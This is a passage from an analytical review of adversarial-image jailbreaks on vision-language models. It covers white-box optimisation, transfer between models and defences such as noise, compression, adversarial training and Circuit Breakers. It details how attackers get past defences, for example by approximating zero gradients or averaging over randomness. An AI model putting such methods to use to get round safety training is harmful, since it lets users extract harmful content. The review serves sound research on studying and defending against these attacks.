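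The studies also measure success differently. Carlini and colleagues' programs always chose the most probable token, so each test had one fixed result. Qi and colleagues sampled ten answers at random and reported the share that were harmful. A user who can try again needs only one success. If every attempt had a 50% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4 answered about half of the requests about violence and crime, so a patient user might often have gotten an answer without an adversarial image. Repeated attempts would help less if the model always refused some requests and always answered others, which the average would not show.

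Small test sets make close rankings unreliable even when the same judge scores all the results. On 100 requests, a measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%. Results also depend on how difficult the requests are and whether the researchers made a new image for each target or used one image for all of them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that manual evaluation has no universally recognised standard and offer their results only as a proof of concept.

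A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems, because the model, requests and judge stay the same. The rise from 4% to 92% on LLaVA is therefore strong evidence that the image caused the compliance. Readers can conclude very little from the difference between that 92% and another paper's 96%, because the model, requests or judge may differ.

### Results on newer open models

The early experiments used models from 2023, some of which had weak safety training. In 2025, Rahmatullaev and colleagues attacked newer models, using images optimised with varied agreeable phrases. They computed gradients through the whole model, as in PGD. However, they used a different optimiser, AdamW, and limited the change to each pixel with a smooth function instead of a projection. They used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the models' answers to SafeBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

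| Model | Unsafe answers without an attack | Unsafe answers with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 87.3% |

Three of the four models gave almost no unsafe answers without the attack, so high baselines can't explain these results, though they could partly explain those for MiniGPT-4. The exact rates are less certain because Llama Guard judged the answers without seeing the requests.

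A comparison of judges in the same paper suggests how large such errors can be. Rahmatullaev and colleagues had Llama Guard and SafeBench's own "jury" protocol rate the benchmark's ready-made attacks, which combine harmful text with images. The jury's success rates were 3.8% for Phi and 38.4% for LLaVA, a tenfold difference, while Llama Guard's were 16.1% and 28.9%, less than twofold. The researchers considered the two methods comparable and chose Llama Guard because it was much cheaper. But if Llama Guard overcounted Phi's unsafe answers by a similar amount in the main experiment, Phi might not be the most vulnerable of the four models.

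They also found that saving an image could break the attack, because saving rounds the pixel values. This rounding changed the model's output in some early tests, although it does little in a linear model. Success rates measured on unrounded images could therefore overstate how often the attack works for someone who has to upload a file. The researchers added slight noise during the optimisation so that the image would not depend on exact pixel values.

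*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on the ATLAS Challenge competition, contains higher figures from one team. On 350 harmful requests, the team reported white-box success rates of 91.6% on Qwen-VL-7B and 98.9% on InternVL-2-7B. The method also disguised the wording of the requests. When the team tested the parts separately, white-box optimisation succeeded 72.8% of the time and disguised wording succeeded 64.6% of the time, so someone without access to the weights could have achieved much of the result. The competition's official score for the entry was 81.3, but the organisers may have calculated it differently from the team's success rates.

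By early 2026, researchers had applied white-box image attacks to Qwen3-VL. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* spreads a harmful input over several images and describes the success rate of the attack's optimised version as strong. One complete jailbreak took about 112 seconds on two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on one processor to make an image for the fixed-sentence attack, but that image had to work with any question. A determined attacker could rent the hardware for either attack.

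*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes optimised images as achieving "near-perfect success" on the model they were made for. This is accurate for forced text, and it fits 2026 work on InternVL-2.5, in which *Attention Hijacking* made the model give a chosen answer to nearly all unrelated questions. It is somewhat too strong for jailbreaks on recent models, where success rates were 65% on Llama 3.2 Vision and 73% on Qwen2-VL. Those rates are lower limits on the models' vulnerability, because a better attack could raise them.

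Much lower success rates for recent models usually come from transfer tests, in which images optimised on one model are used to attack another. In *FORCE* (2025), for example, ordinary PGD images optimised on another model succeeded on only 5% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL. This result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-VL would resist an attack using its own gradients.

### Attacks that only make answers wrong

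Some recent studies use PGD on open models without attempting a jailbreak. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on VQA v2, a standard test of answering questions about photographs. Their attack was untargeted, meaning it made the correct answer less likely without aiming for a particular replacement. They measured how much accuracy fell.

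Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy than LLaVA, but its accuracy fell less under attack, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that high scores on ordinary benchmarks don't guarantee robustness, and suggest that architecture and training may explain the difference. The lower starting point may also explain some of it, because a model that gets more questions wrong before the attack has fewer correct answers to lose.

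This result is little evidence of how well Llama 3.2 Vision refuses harmful requests. VQA v2 consists of questions about things like the colour of a bus, so the attack does not have to overcome safety training. Fox and colleagues measured lost accuracy, so an image that reduced the model to gibberish would count as a complete success even though it would not be a jailbreak. A jailbroken model might also still describe the bus correctly. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA under Fox and colleagues' attack, but the 11-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 65% of harmful requests when Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested a different attack.

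Accuracy attacks matter most to honest users. Someone who relies on a model to read a road sign or a medicine label could be harmed by a wrong answer that contains nothing a safety filter would flag. The drop in accuracy is the right measure for these attacks, and researchers can calculate it without judging whether a paragraph is harmful.

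## Whether the images work on other models

Only the company that runs a closed model can compute gradients through it, but an attacker can optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. If images transferred reliably in this way, attackers could use any open model to develop attacks on closed ones. The high success rates on the models they were optimised on would matter mainly for products that run open weights if the images rarely transfer.

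*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models. Adversarial images often fool image classifiers that the attacker had no access to. GCG's developers reported that text strings built on open models jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although later research questioned how widely such strings work.

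### Conflicting early results

Qi and colleagues found some transfer between the three models they attacked. They tested the images made to attack each model on the other two, using the same 1,225 text openings, and counted how often Perspective API marked the continuation as toxic.

| Image optimised on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA with LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
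| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2 | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

An image optimised on MiniGPT-4 nearly doubled LLaVA's rate of toxic continuations, from 9.2% to 17.9%. The increase of about 107 continuations is far too large to be chance, but an image optimised on LLaVA itself raised the rate to 52.3%. Transfer was strongest between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a frozen Vicuna language model and a vision encoder. MiniGPT-4's image raised InstructBLIP's rate by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 27.1 for InstructBLIP's own image. The table somewhat overstates typical transfer because, for each pair of models, Qi and colleagues reported only the strongest result from four perturbation limits.

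*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* claims that jailbreaks transfer to other models. The researchers optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 together, then tried 100 new harmful requests on four other models. They report that combining two such images gave success rates of 59% on both mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA. Averaged over the two images, the rates were 42%, 30%, 19% and 21%, in the same order. They counted an answer as a success if it gave the harmful content, if it partly addressed the request and partly described the image, or if it only reworded the request. On InstructBLIP, direct answers made up only 6 of the 33 percentage points.

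Bailey and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA write a fixed sentence and tested them on BLIP-2, then did the reverse. The success rate was 0% both times. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. It did lower the loss on BLIP-2, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this loss is an average per token, as is usual, a typical target token still had a probability of only 2% to 5%, so BLIP-2 had almost no chance of writing the whole sentence.

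### A test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on more than 40 open LVLMs. They mainly used Prismatic, a suite of models that differ in their encoders, language models and training data. They also built 18 more models by combining six language models with three choices of vision encoder. They used a different optimiser from PGD but computed the gradient through the whole model in the same way.

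The researchers wanted answers that were both harmful and useful to the person asking. Claude 3 Opus, a closed language model, rated each answer from 1 for safe to 5 for harmful and useful, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. They also tried two specialised classifiers, including a version of Llama Guard, but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own judgement.

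The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared a vision encoder or language model with the attacked model.

Attacking several models together often improves transfer, because the image has to exploit weaknesses that they share. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore optimised images on three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even with new requests, but failed on every model outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and optimising for much longer did not produce transfer.

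They then looked for cases where transfer would be easier. Four models started from identical weights, including the connector's, and differed only in training data. One was trained on the LLaVA-1.5 data, and the others on the same data plus one or two further datasets. An image optimised on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

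Images also transferred partially between versions of a single model. The researchers attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tested the resulting image on later versions. The effect faded as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. More training on the same examples was therefore enough to undo most of the attack's effect.

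Images did not always transfer between models with identical starting weights. In one pair, the first model's connector and language model were trained together throughout, while the second model's connector was trained alone first, as in the original LLaVA. An image optimised on the first model had no effect on the second.

In a final experiment, the researchers optimised images on ensembles of models that closely resembled the target. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew from one model to two and then eight, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The model that had trained its connector separately was again the exception, resisting even the image optimised on eight. Schaeffer and colleagues have no precise definition of "highly similar", so an attacker can't yet tell from two models' specifications whether an image will transfer between them.

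### Why transfer might fail

Schaeffer and colleagues take the exception as a sign that the connector plays a critical part. In the earlier brown dog example, the connector multiplied feature A by −2 and feature B by 0.4, and the attacker had to darken a pixel to make "cat" more likely. Suppose a second model has the same encoder and language model, but its connector multiplies A by −0.5 and B by 0.8. Brightening the pixel now lowers the loss by 0.165, so darkening it makes "cat" less likely. Both connectors might work equally well on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain the combinations of features found in an adversarial image.

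Schaeffer and colleagues also conjecture that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. Their images had 786,432 pixel values, so a vast number of images may jailbreak any given model. Even most images that work on eight models may depend on peculiarities of those eight. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once was no harder than jailbreaking one.

The linear example with 150,528 pixel values shows why similarity between models could matter so much. In that example, a budget of 16/255 raised the probability of "cat" from 0.007 to 0.988. Another model could have weights of the same size, but with some of the signs reversed.

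| Share of weights with the same sign | Probability of "cat" on the other model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.043 |
| 70% | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.93 |

If the signs match at only 50% of the pixels, the models are unrelated and the image does no more than random noise would. Suppose instead that the attacker has seven models, and each matches the target's signs at a different random 70% of the pixels. If the attacker moves every pixel in the direction that helps on most of the seven, the direction is right for the target at 87% of the pixels, and the probability of "cat" on the target rises from 0.23 to 0.89. With seven unrelated models, the majority would be right at only half the pixels, and adding more models would not help. This matches the pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues found, although real models are not linear and the cause may be different.

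Another possible explanation comes from tests on image classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). Attacks transferred between classifiers when they changed an image's pixels, but those that changed the numbers at a chosen layer inside a network worked on that network and showed little or no transfer to others. All the classifiers receive the same pixels, but each represents them differently in its inner layers. An image jailbreak also begins with pixels, but it has to influence a language model that receives the image only as vectors from its own connector, so it may behave more like an attack on an inner layer. Text jailbreaks may transfer better because different language models accept the same written words.

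### What each study counted as transfer

Differences in measurement explain part of the conflict.

| Study | What counted as success | Result on models not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A classifier marks the text as toxic | Rises of 9 to 23 percentage points |
| *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* | A relevant answer, including a partial answer or a rewording | 28% to 59%, with no baseline |
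| Bailey and colleagues | The exact target sentence | 0% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | A harmful answer that helps the user | Little or no rise, except on highly similar models |

An image optimised on insults could make another model ruder without making it more willing to answer forbidden requests, so the results from Qi and colleagues and from Schaeffer and colleagues can both be correct.

The reported 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 is harder to reconcile, because all of those answers counted as direct responses. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the paper's claim of transfer, mainly because it gives no success rates without an attack. The rate of about 25% on LLaVA was close to what their own models scored with no adversarial image, and random sampling alone could move those scores by 10 percentage points. They also took a published example of successful transfer to LLaVA, removed the image, and got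 almost the same answer. Their other criticism, that the paper counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, is weaker, because the paper says that irrelevant answers counted as failures. Without a baseline, the 59% could reflect transfer, weak safety training in mPLUG-Owl2, or both.

The negative result has limits too. Schaeffer and colleagues worked mainly with one suite of models and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They say they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist.

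### A claim of better transfer in 2026

Cui and colleagues claim to have made such an image with a method they call UltraBreak. They optimised it on a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using their loss based on meaning and restricting the patterns the image could contain. They tested it on five other open models, including some from unrelated families, and had a language model judge whether the answers met the harmful requests. On AdvBench, a benchmark of such requests, average success on the five models rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2% with the image.

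The attack also changes the wording of the requests, so the image alone doesn't account for its success. Cui and colleagues tested the reworded requests without the image on four of the five models.

| Model | No attack | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

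On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for nearly all of the increase. On the other three models, adding the image raised average success from 4.3% to 45.9%, which is good evidence of transfer. The answers were also somewhat useful. A second evaluator scored how specific and convincing they were from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.02 without an attack to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. Results on SafeBench are less informative because the five models complied with 41% of its requests before the attack.

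The evidence from closed models is much weaker. The success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so each increase is only five to seven extra answers. Cui and colleagues excluded the most harmful requests from this test. They also report no text-only results for it, so the image's contribution is unknown. All three models are small versions, not their companies' flagships.

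Cui and colleagues think earlier images failed to transfer because the usual loss targets one exact wording, which leads to patterns that exploit details of the attacked model. When they removed the restrictions on the image, it still worked well on the attacked model, but its average success on AdvBench across the four other models was 29.9%, not much more than the 25.5% for the text alone. Average success on those models was 40.2% with the restrictions and the usual loss, and 57.6% with the full method. The drop without the restrictions fits Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture that images have too much freedom.

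The restricted images contained shapes resembling text, much as Bailey and colleagues' moving patches contained legible words. Cui and colleagues suggest that different models respond to these shapes in similar ways because many LVLMs learn to read text in pictures. The images also tended to transfer better when the model used to make them was larger or the target model was smaller, so larger open models might make the attack more effective.

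The same experiments give further evidence that older methods transfer poorly. An earlier attack that optimises an image and added text together succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests to the attacked model. On the other five models, its success rate averaged 5.2%, slightly less than the rate with no attack.

### Attacks through the vision encoder

Encoder-only attacks can work on many models without gradients from any of their language models. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) made ordinary-looking images whose CLIP output resembled that of harmful content, paired them with harmless-sounding text, and reported high success rates on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. Such an image should affect any model that uses the same encoder unchanged, because the model's connector was trained on the kind of output that ordinary pictures produce. An end-to-end attack can rely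 on outputs that no ordinary picture produces, which may be why sharing an encoder did not help attacks transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. Bailey and colleagues point out that attacks on the encoder's output change what a model perceives in an image, so they do not easily extend to hidden instructions, such as one to email a user's text to a stranger.

### Products built on open models

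An attack on a product that runs a published model unchanged doesn't need to transfer, because the attacker can download the same weights. Bailey and colleagues expect developers to keep building many consumer applications on open models.

Fine-tuning the model gives a company some protection, but how much is hard to predict. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, training on additional datasets left the image with roughly a third to three-fifths of its effect, and two more passes through the original data removed most of the effect. A short fine-tuning run would presumably change the model less and leave more of the attack intact. Retraining the connector from new starting weights might protect the model better, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and Cui and colleagues' image worked across unrelated model families.

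An attacker may also be able to download other models fine-tuned from the same base as a company's private model. The results for ensembles of highly similar models suggest that an image optimised on several of the downloaded models could work almost as well on the private one. The same risk arises if a developer publishes early versions of a model and keeps only the final weights secret.

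## Defences and how they are tested

A developer can defend an LVLM by altering the image before the encoder receives it, training the model to withstand adversarial images, changing the language model's internal computation when it begins a harmful answer, or checking the answer afterwards. Nearly any of these defences looks effective against images that an attacker optimised without knowing about it. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind, is a harder test.

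### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

PGD depends on a useful gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless, without reducing the number of adversarial images that exist. Athalye and colleagues, whose 2018 work on image classifiers led to the tokenizer shortcut for Chameleon, call this obfuscated gradients.

If a developer rounds every pixel to one of four brightness levels before the image enters the model, the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow and the defence seems perfect. An attacker can get round this by applying the rounding in the forward pass but computing the gradient as if the pixels had passed through unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough for the attack. Chameleon's codebook was an accidental defence of this type, and the one-hot shortcut partly defeated it.

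Randomness can also make gradients unreliable. Suppose a defence shifts each image sideways by one of three amounts, chosen at random. Brightening a certain pixel lowers the attacker's loss by 0.3 under one shift and raises it by 0.1 under each of the other two. An attacker who computes the gradient for a single shift will move the pixel the wrong way two times out of three. Averaged over all three shifts, brightening lowers the loss by about 0.03, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation (EOT), and it requires one forward and one backward pass for every random draw.

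Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack used to test it. In one of Malik and colleagues' tests, LLaVA with the robust FARE encoder had a caption score of about 117 on ordinary photographs. The score was still 114 on images optimised against LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder, using a budget of 8/255, but it was 19 on images optimised against the FARE version. Researchers who tested FARE only on the images optimised against the CLIP version would have concluded that it was almost immune.

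A test of a defence also needs a strong attack. Earlier research had found that changing the prompt, for instance by warning the model that someone may have tampered with the image, made LVLMs more robust. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger version of APGD and found only marginal gains in robustness on models with an ordinary encoder.

### Noise, compression and purification

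The simplest defence adds random noise to every image. This works much better on real models than in the linear example with 150,528 pixel values, where it would be almost useless because random changes mostly cancel out. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised the scores of an ordinary LLaVA under attack from near zero to roughly the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered images.

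They attribute this to adversarial images being unstable, so that a small change in almost any direction moves their features back towards those of the original photograph. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity between an adversarial image's features and those of its original was 0.53, and it rose to 0.71 when they added noise to the adversarial image. With a robust encoder, the similarity was about 0.95 before they added noise, so noise could increase it only slightly.

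Malik and colleagues tried an attacker who knew about the noise and used EOT to average over it. The noise still helped substantially, but they write that the benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. They recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know what happens to the image, and that caution seems right. Rahmatullaev and colleagues had a similar problem when rounding broke their images, so they added noise during the optimisation.

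More noise also damages ordinary images, which limits how much a developer can add. In Malik and colleagues' tests of everyday image faults, LLaVA's caption score was 34% lower at the most severe level of Gaussian noise than at the mildest, and its accuracy on a set of questions was 19% lower.

JPEG compression harms captions less, with the caption score falling by only 11% between the mildest compression and the most severe. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. An adversarial change that alternates between neighbouring pixels consists mostly of fine patterns, so much of it disappears. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested compression against PGD with a budget of 2/255. Compression raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack from 45% to 68% on questions about photographs, and from 25% to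 51% on ImageNet-D, a test of recognising objects in artificially varied scenes. Random changes to the image, another common defence, did slightly better, at 70% and 55%.

These figures come from ordinary PGD, so they show how much compression weakens an attack that does not anticipate it. JPEG's rounding has a zero derivative, as does rounding to four brightness levels, and an attacker can approximate it in the same way. The attacker can also favour coarse patterns, which compression preserves. The letter-like shapes in Cui and colleagues' images and in Bailey and colleagues' moving patches would probably survive compression well.

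Diffusion purification redraws the image using a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier adds enough noise to drown out the adversarial pattern, then uses the model to remove the noise. The main shapes guide the reconstruction, but the model has to generate new fine detail to replace what the noise destroyed. A purified photograph of a medicine label might therefore look sharp but show the wrong dose. The repeated denoising also slows down every request.

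Qi and colleagues applied purification to their jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4. For the image with a budget of 64/255, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 67.2% to between about 30% and 39%, depending on the settings. The rate with an ordinary image was 34.8%, so purification removed nearly all of the attack's effect. But the attacker had optimised the image without the purifier. An adaptive attacker would have to compute gradients through every denoising step and average them over the random noise, which takes far more computation and memory. This makes the attack harder to carry out, but it doesn't rule out the existence of images that survive purification.

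A developer might also try to reject suspicious images instead of cleaning them. Filters catch GCG's odd token strings by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence is under a model. Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as text, so Rando and colleagues could compute the same measure for their jailbreak images. GCG's text raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51. The jailbreak images lowered it by 1.14 and 1.21 compared with 50 harmless images. A filter that rejects improbable inputs would therefore be more likely to accept the jailbreak images than the harmless ones.

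### Asking the question in several ways

PDA (Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation) varies the text and leaves the image unchanged. A separate language model rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all fifteen, the separate model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results decides the final answer. If an attack makes the vision-language model call a T-shirt a pair of jeans, it may still correctly answer questions about where the garment is worn, and those answers may outvote the mistake.

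Xu and colleagues tested PDA against PGD with larger budgets and against EOT attacks that averaged over the rewritten questions, the simpler questions or both. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | Photograph questions, no defence | Photograph questions, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 17% | 54% | 39% | 72% |
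| EOT over rewritten questions | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| EOT over simpler questions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| EOT over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

PDA thus passed an adaptive attack, whereas the JPEG result does not show that JPEG compression would. However, the attacks on PDA were probably too weak to show whether it withstands strong ones. The images designed to beat PDA also did more damage to the undefended model than plain PGD did, so plain PGD had not found the most harmful images. On photograph questions, averaging over both sources of randomness worked worse than averaging over either one alone. With a budget of 8/255, the undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of these questions correctly, whereas Malik and colleagues' stronger attack with the same budget reduced the accuracy of a LLaVA-1.5 model of the same size to zero on questions from the same benchmark.

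Some of PDA's improvement comes from asking better questions rather than from resisting attacks, since it raised accuracy even on unaltered ImageNet-D images, from 62.5% to 75.8%. It is also slow, taking 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5 with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, although a simpler version that only rewrites the question and takes a vote needed 5.5.

PDA relies on the model making different mistakes when the question is reworded. Bailey and colleagues' images produced the same sentence in response to all 1,000 new instructions. Against such an image, all fifteen answers would agree and the vote would return the attacker's chosen sentence. Xu and colleagues' experiments concern wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. A majority vote over five versions of a forbidden request would help little if the image had weakened the model's refusal of all five.

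### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data. For each training example, a program first looks for the change to the image that most increases the loss on the correct answer, then updates the model's weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Formally, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, q,\, y)\right]$$

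where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change to the image $x$, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the correct answer. The condition under "max" keeps every pixel value within the budget $\epsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples. The program finds $\delta$ with a few steps of PGD. With three steps, each update takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training.

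In a linear model, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can move the output by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training favours smaller weights. A faint pattern that is informative on ordinary photographs may then help the model less than it helps an attacker. The model stops using that pattern, and its accuracy on unaltered images tends to fall.

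Training only the vision encoder is cheaper than training the whole LVLM. FARE begins with an ordinary CLIP encoder and looks for the small change to each image that moves the encoder's features furthest from CLIP's features for the original. The training then pulls them back:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x) \right\|_2^2\right]$$

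Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original. Training requires no captions or labels, and a developer can put the finished encoder into an existing LVLM because its features remain similar to CLIP's. Malik and colleagues argue that having to stay close to CLIP also limits how robust FARE can make the encoder, because CLIP itself is fragile.

They therefore tried encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial images from the start, using captioned pictures from the web. AdvXLCLIP-L was the closest in size to LLaVA's usual encoder. They built LLaVA models around the different encoders and tested whether adversarial training of the LVLM itself gave any further benefit. In the table, stage 1 is LLaVA's connector training and stage 2 is its instruction tuning. The scores are averages over two sets of captions and four sets of questions, and the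 attack is their strong version of APGD at 8/255.

| Encoder and training of the LVLM | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP, adversarial in stage 2 | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6% | under 1% |
| FARE, ordinary | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
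| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial in stage 2 | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial in both stages | 89.3 | 42.0 | 48.8% | 30.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the robust encoder. Adversarial training of an LVLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder nearly halved its caption score on unaltered photographs and gave no protection. A likely reason is that attacks change the encoder's features so much that the later components cannot recover the right answer. With a robust encoder, adversarial training in the second stage helped a little, and extending it to the first stage added almost nothing. Also updating the encoder during the second stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

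These results are more trustworthy than those for noise or JPEG, because the researchers optimised the images directly against each defended model. The models have no deliberate randomness or rounding that would hide a gradient, and attacks from a different family gave consistent results. The scores are still upper limits on robustness, because a better attack might lower them further. With the same budget, the weaker version of APGD left AdvXLCLIP-L with a caption score of 64.1, and the stronger version lowered it by another 22 points.

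Scores on clean test photographs also understate how much robust encoders reduce performance. LLaVA with CLIP lost 14% of its caption score between the lightest and the thickest artificial fog. With AdvXLCLIP-L it lost 61%, and with FARE 84%. In severe low contrast, both robust encoders lost about 94%, compared with 31% for CLIP. A robust encoder could therefore be a poor choice for a camera that works outdoors. AdvXLCLIP-L came close to CLIP in a test of whether the model claims to see objects that are not in the picture, scoring 83.4 to CLIP's 86.4, while FARE scored 77.1.

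Some LVLMs use two encoders, and a robust encoder does not protect an ordinary one paired with it. Malik and colleagues combined AdvXL-G, a relative of AdvXLCLIP-L, with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Under APGD at 4/255, the caption score on one set of photographs was 93 with AdvXL-G alone and 18 with both encoders, because the attacker only has to find a change that works through CLIP.

### Robustness outside the budget

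Malik and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, but a user who uploads a jailbreak image has no reason to stay within it. To see how much protection remained, they repeated Qi and colleagues' attack with far larger budgets and counted how many of about 1,200 text openings led to a continuation that the Detoxify classifier labelled toxic.

| Budget | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial in stage 2 |
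|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 261 |

FARE halved the number of toxic outputs at 16/255, but at 128/255 it produced more of them than the undefended encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L did much better, which is encouraging because nobody had trained it for changes this large. It is hard to say how well it did without a count for an ordinary image, because some of these openings lead to toxic text even without an attack. The attack was also erratic, working less well on CLIP at 64/255 than at 16/255. The flat counts for AdvXLCLIP-L could therefore mean that it is robust, or that the search failed to exploit the larger changes allowed.

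A defence that holds against a small perturbation budget may fail against a large one. Suppose adversarial training cuts every weight in the linear example to a quarter of its size. A budget of 4/255 then raises the probability of "cat" from 0.007 to only 0.012, compared with 0.067 before the training, and the attacker needs four times the budget to get the same effect. But an attacker who can use any image and starts from mid-grey can change each value by half of the full range, which moves the logit by 18.8 and makes "cat" almost certain.

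Real networks are not linear, but the training objective has the same gap, because it covers only image changes within the budget. Training the model to ignore all larger changes would not make sense, since an LVLM has to respond differently to different pictures. Adding a legible instruction to an image is one such larger change, and an encoder that reads signs well will read the instruction too.

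### Interrupting a harmful answer

Circuit Breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is extra training that changes the language model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The training pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values and keeps those for ordinary text as they were. If a jailbroken model starts to write something harmful, the altered activations should make the answer break down. Because the defence responds to what the model is writing, it should in principle work whether the jailbreak came from text or an image. It can still act after the first few words, so it also covers the weakness that attacks exploit by making the model open its answer agreeably.

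Rando and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers into Chameleon-7B using text alone, then attacked the defended model with images and with GCG.

| Attack | Unsafe answers, normal safety training | Unsafe answers, Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image for each request, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image for each request, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| GCG text for each request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
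| Universal image, embedding shortcut, 20 requests | 72.5% | 10.0% |

The paper's most hopeful result is that the Circuit Breakers defence carried over from text to images. However, Rando and colleagues write that it often made the models unusable, answering in gibberish full of special characters. They give no score for harmless questions, so the extent of the damage is unknown, but the results for attacked requests give some indication. With the one-hot images, none of the answers counted as unsafe, but only 66.2% were refusals. Many of the rest were presumably gibberish.

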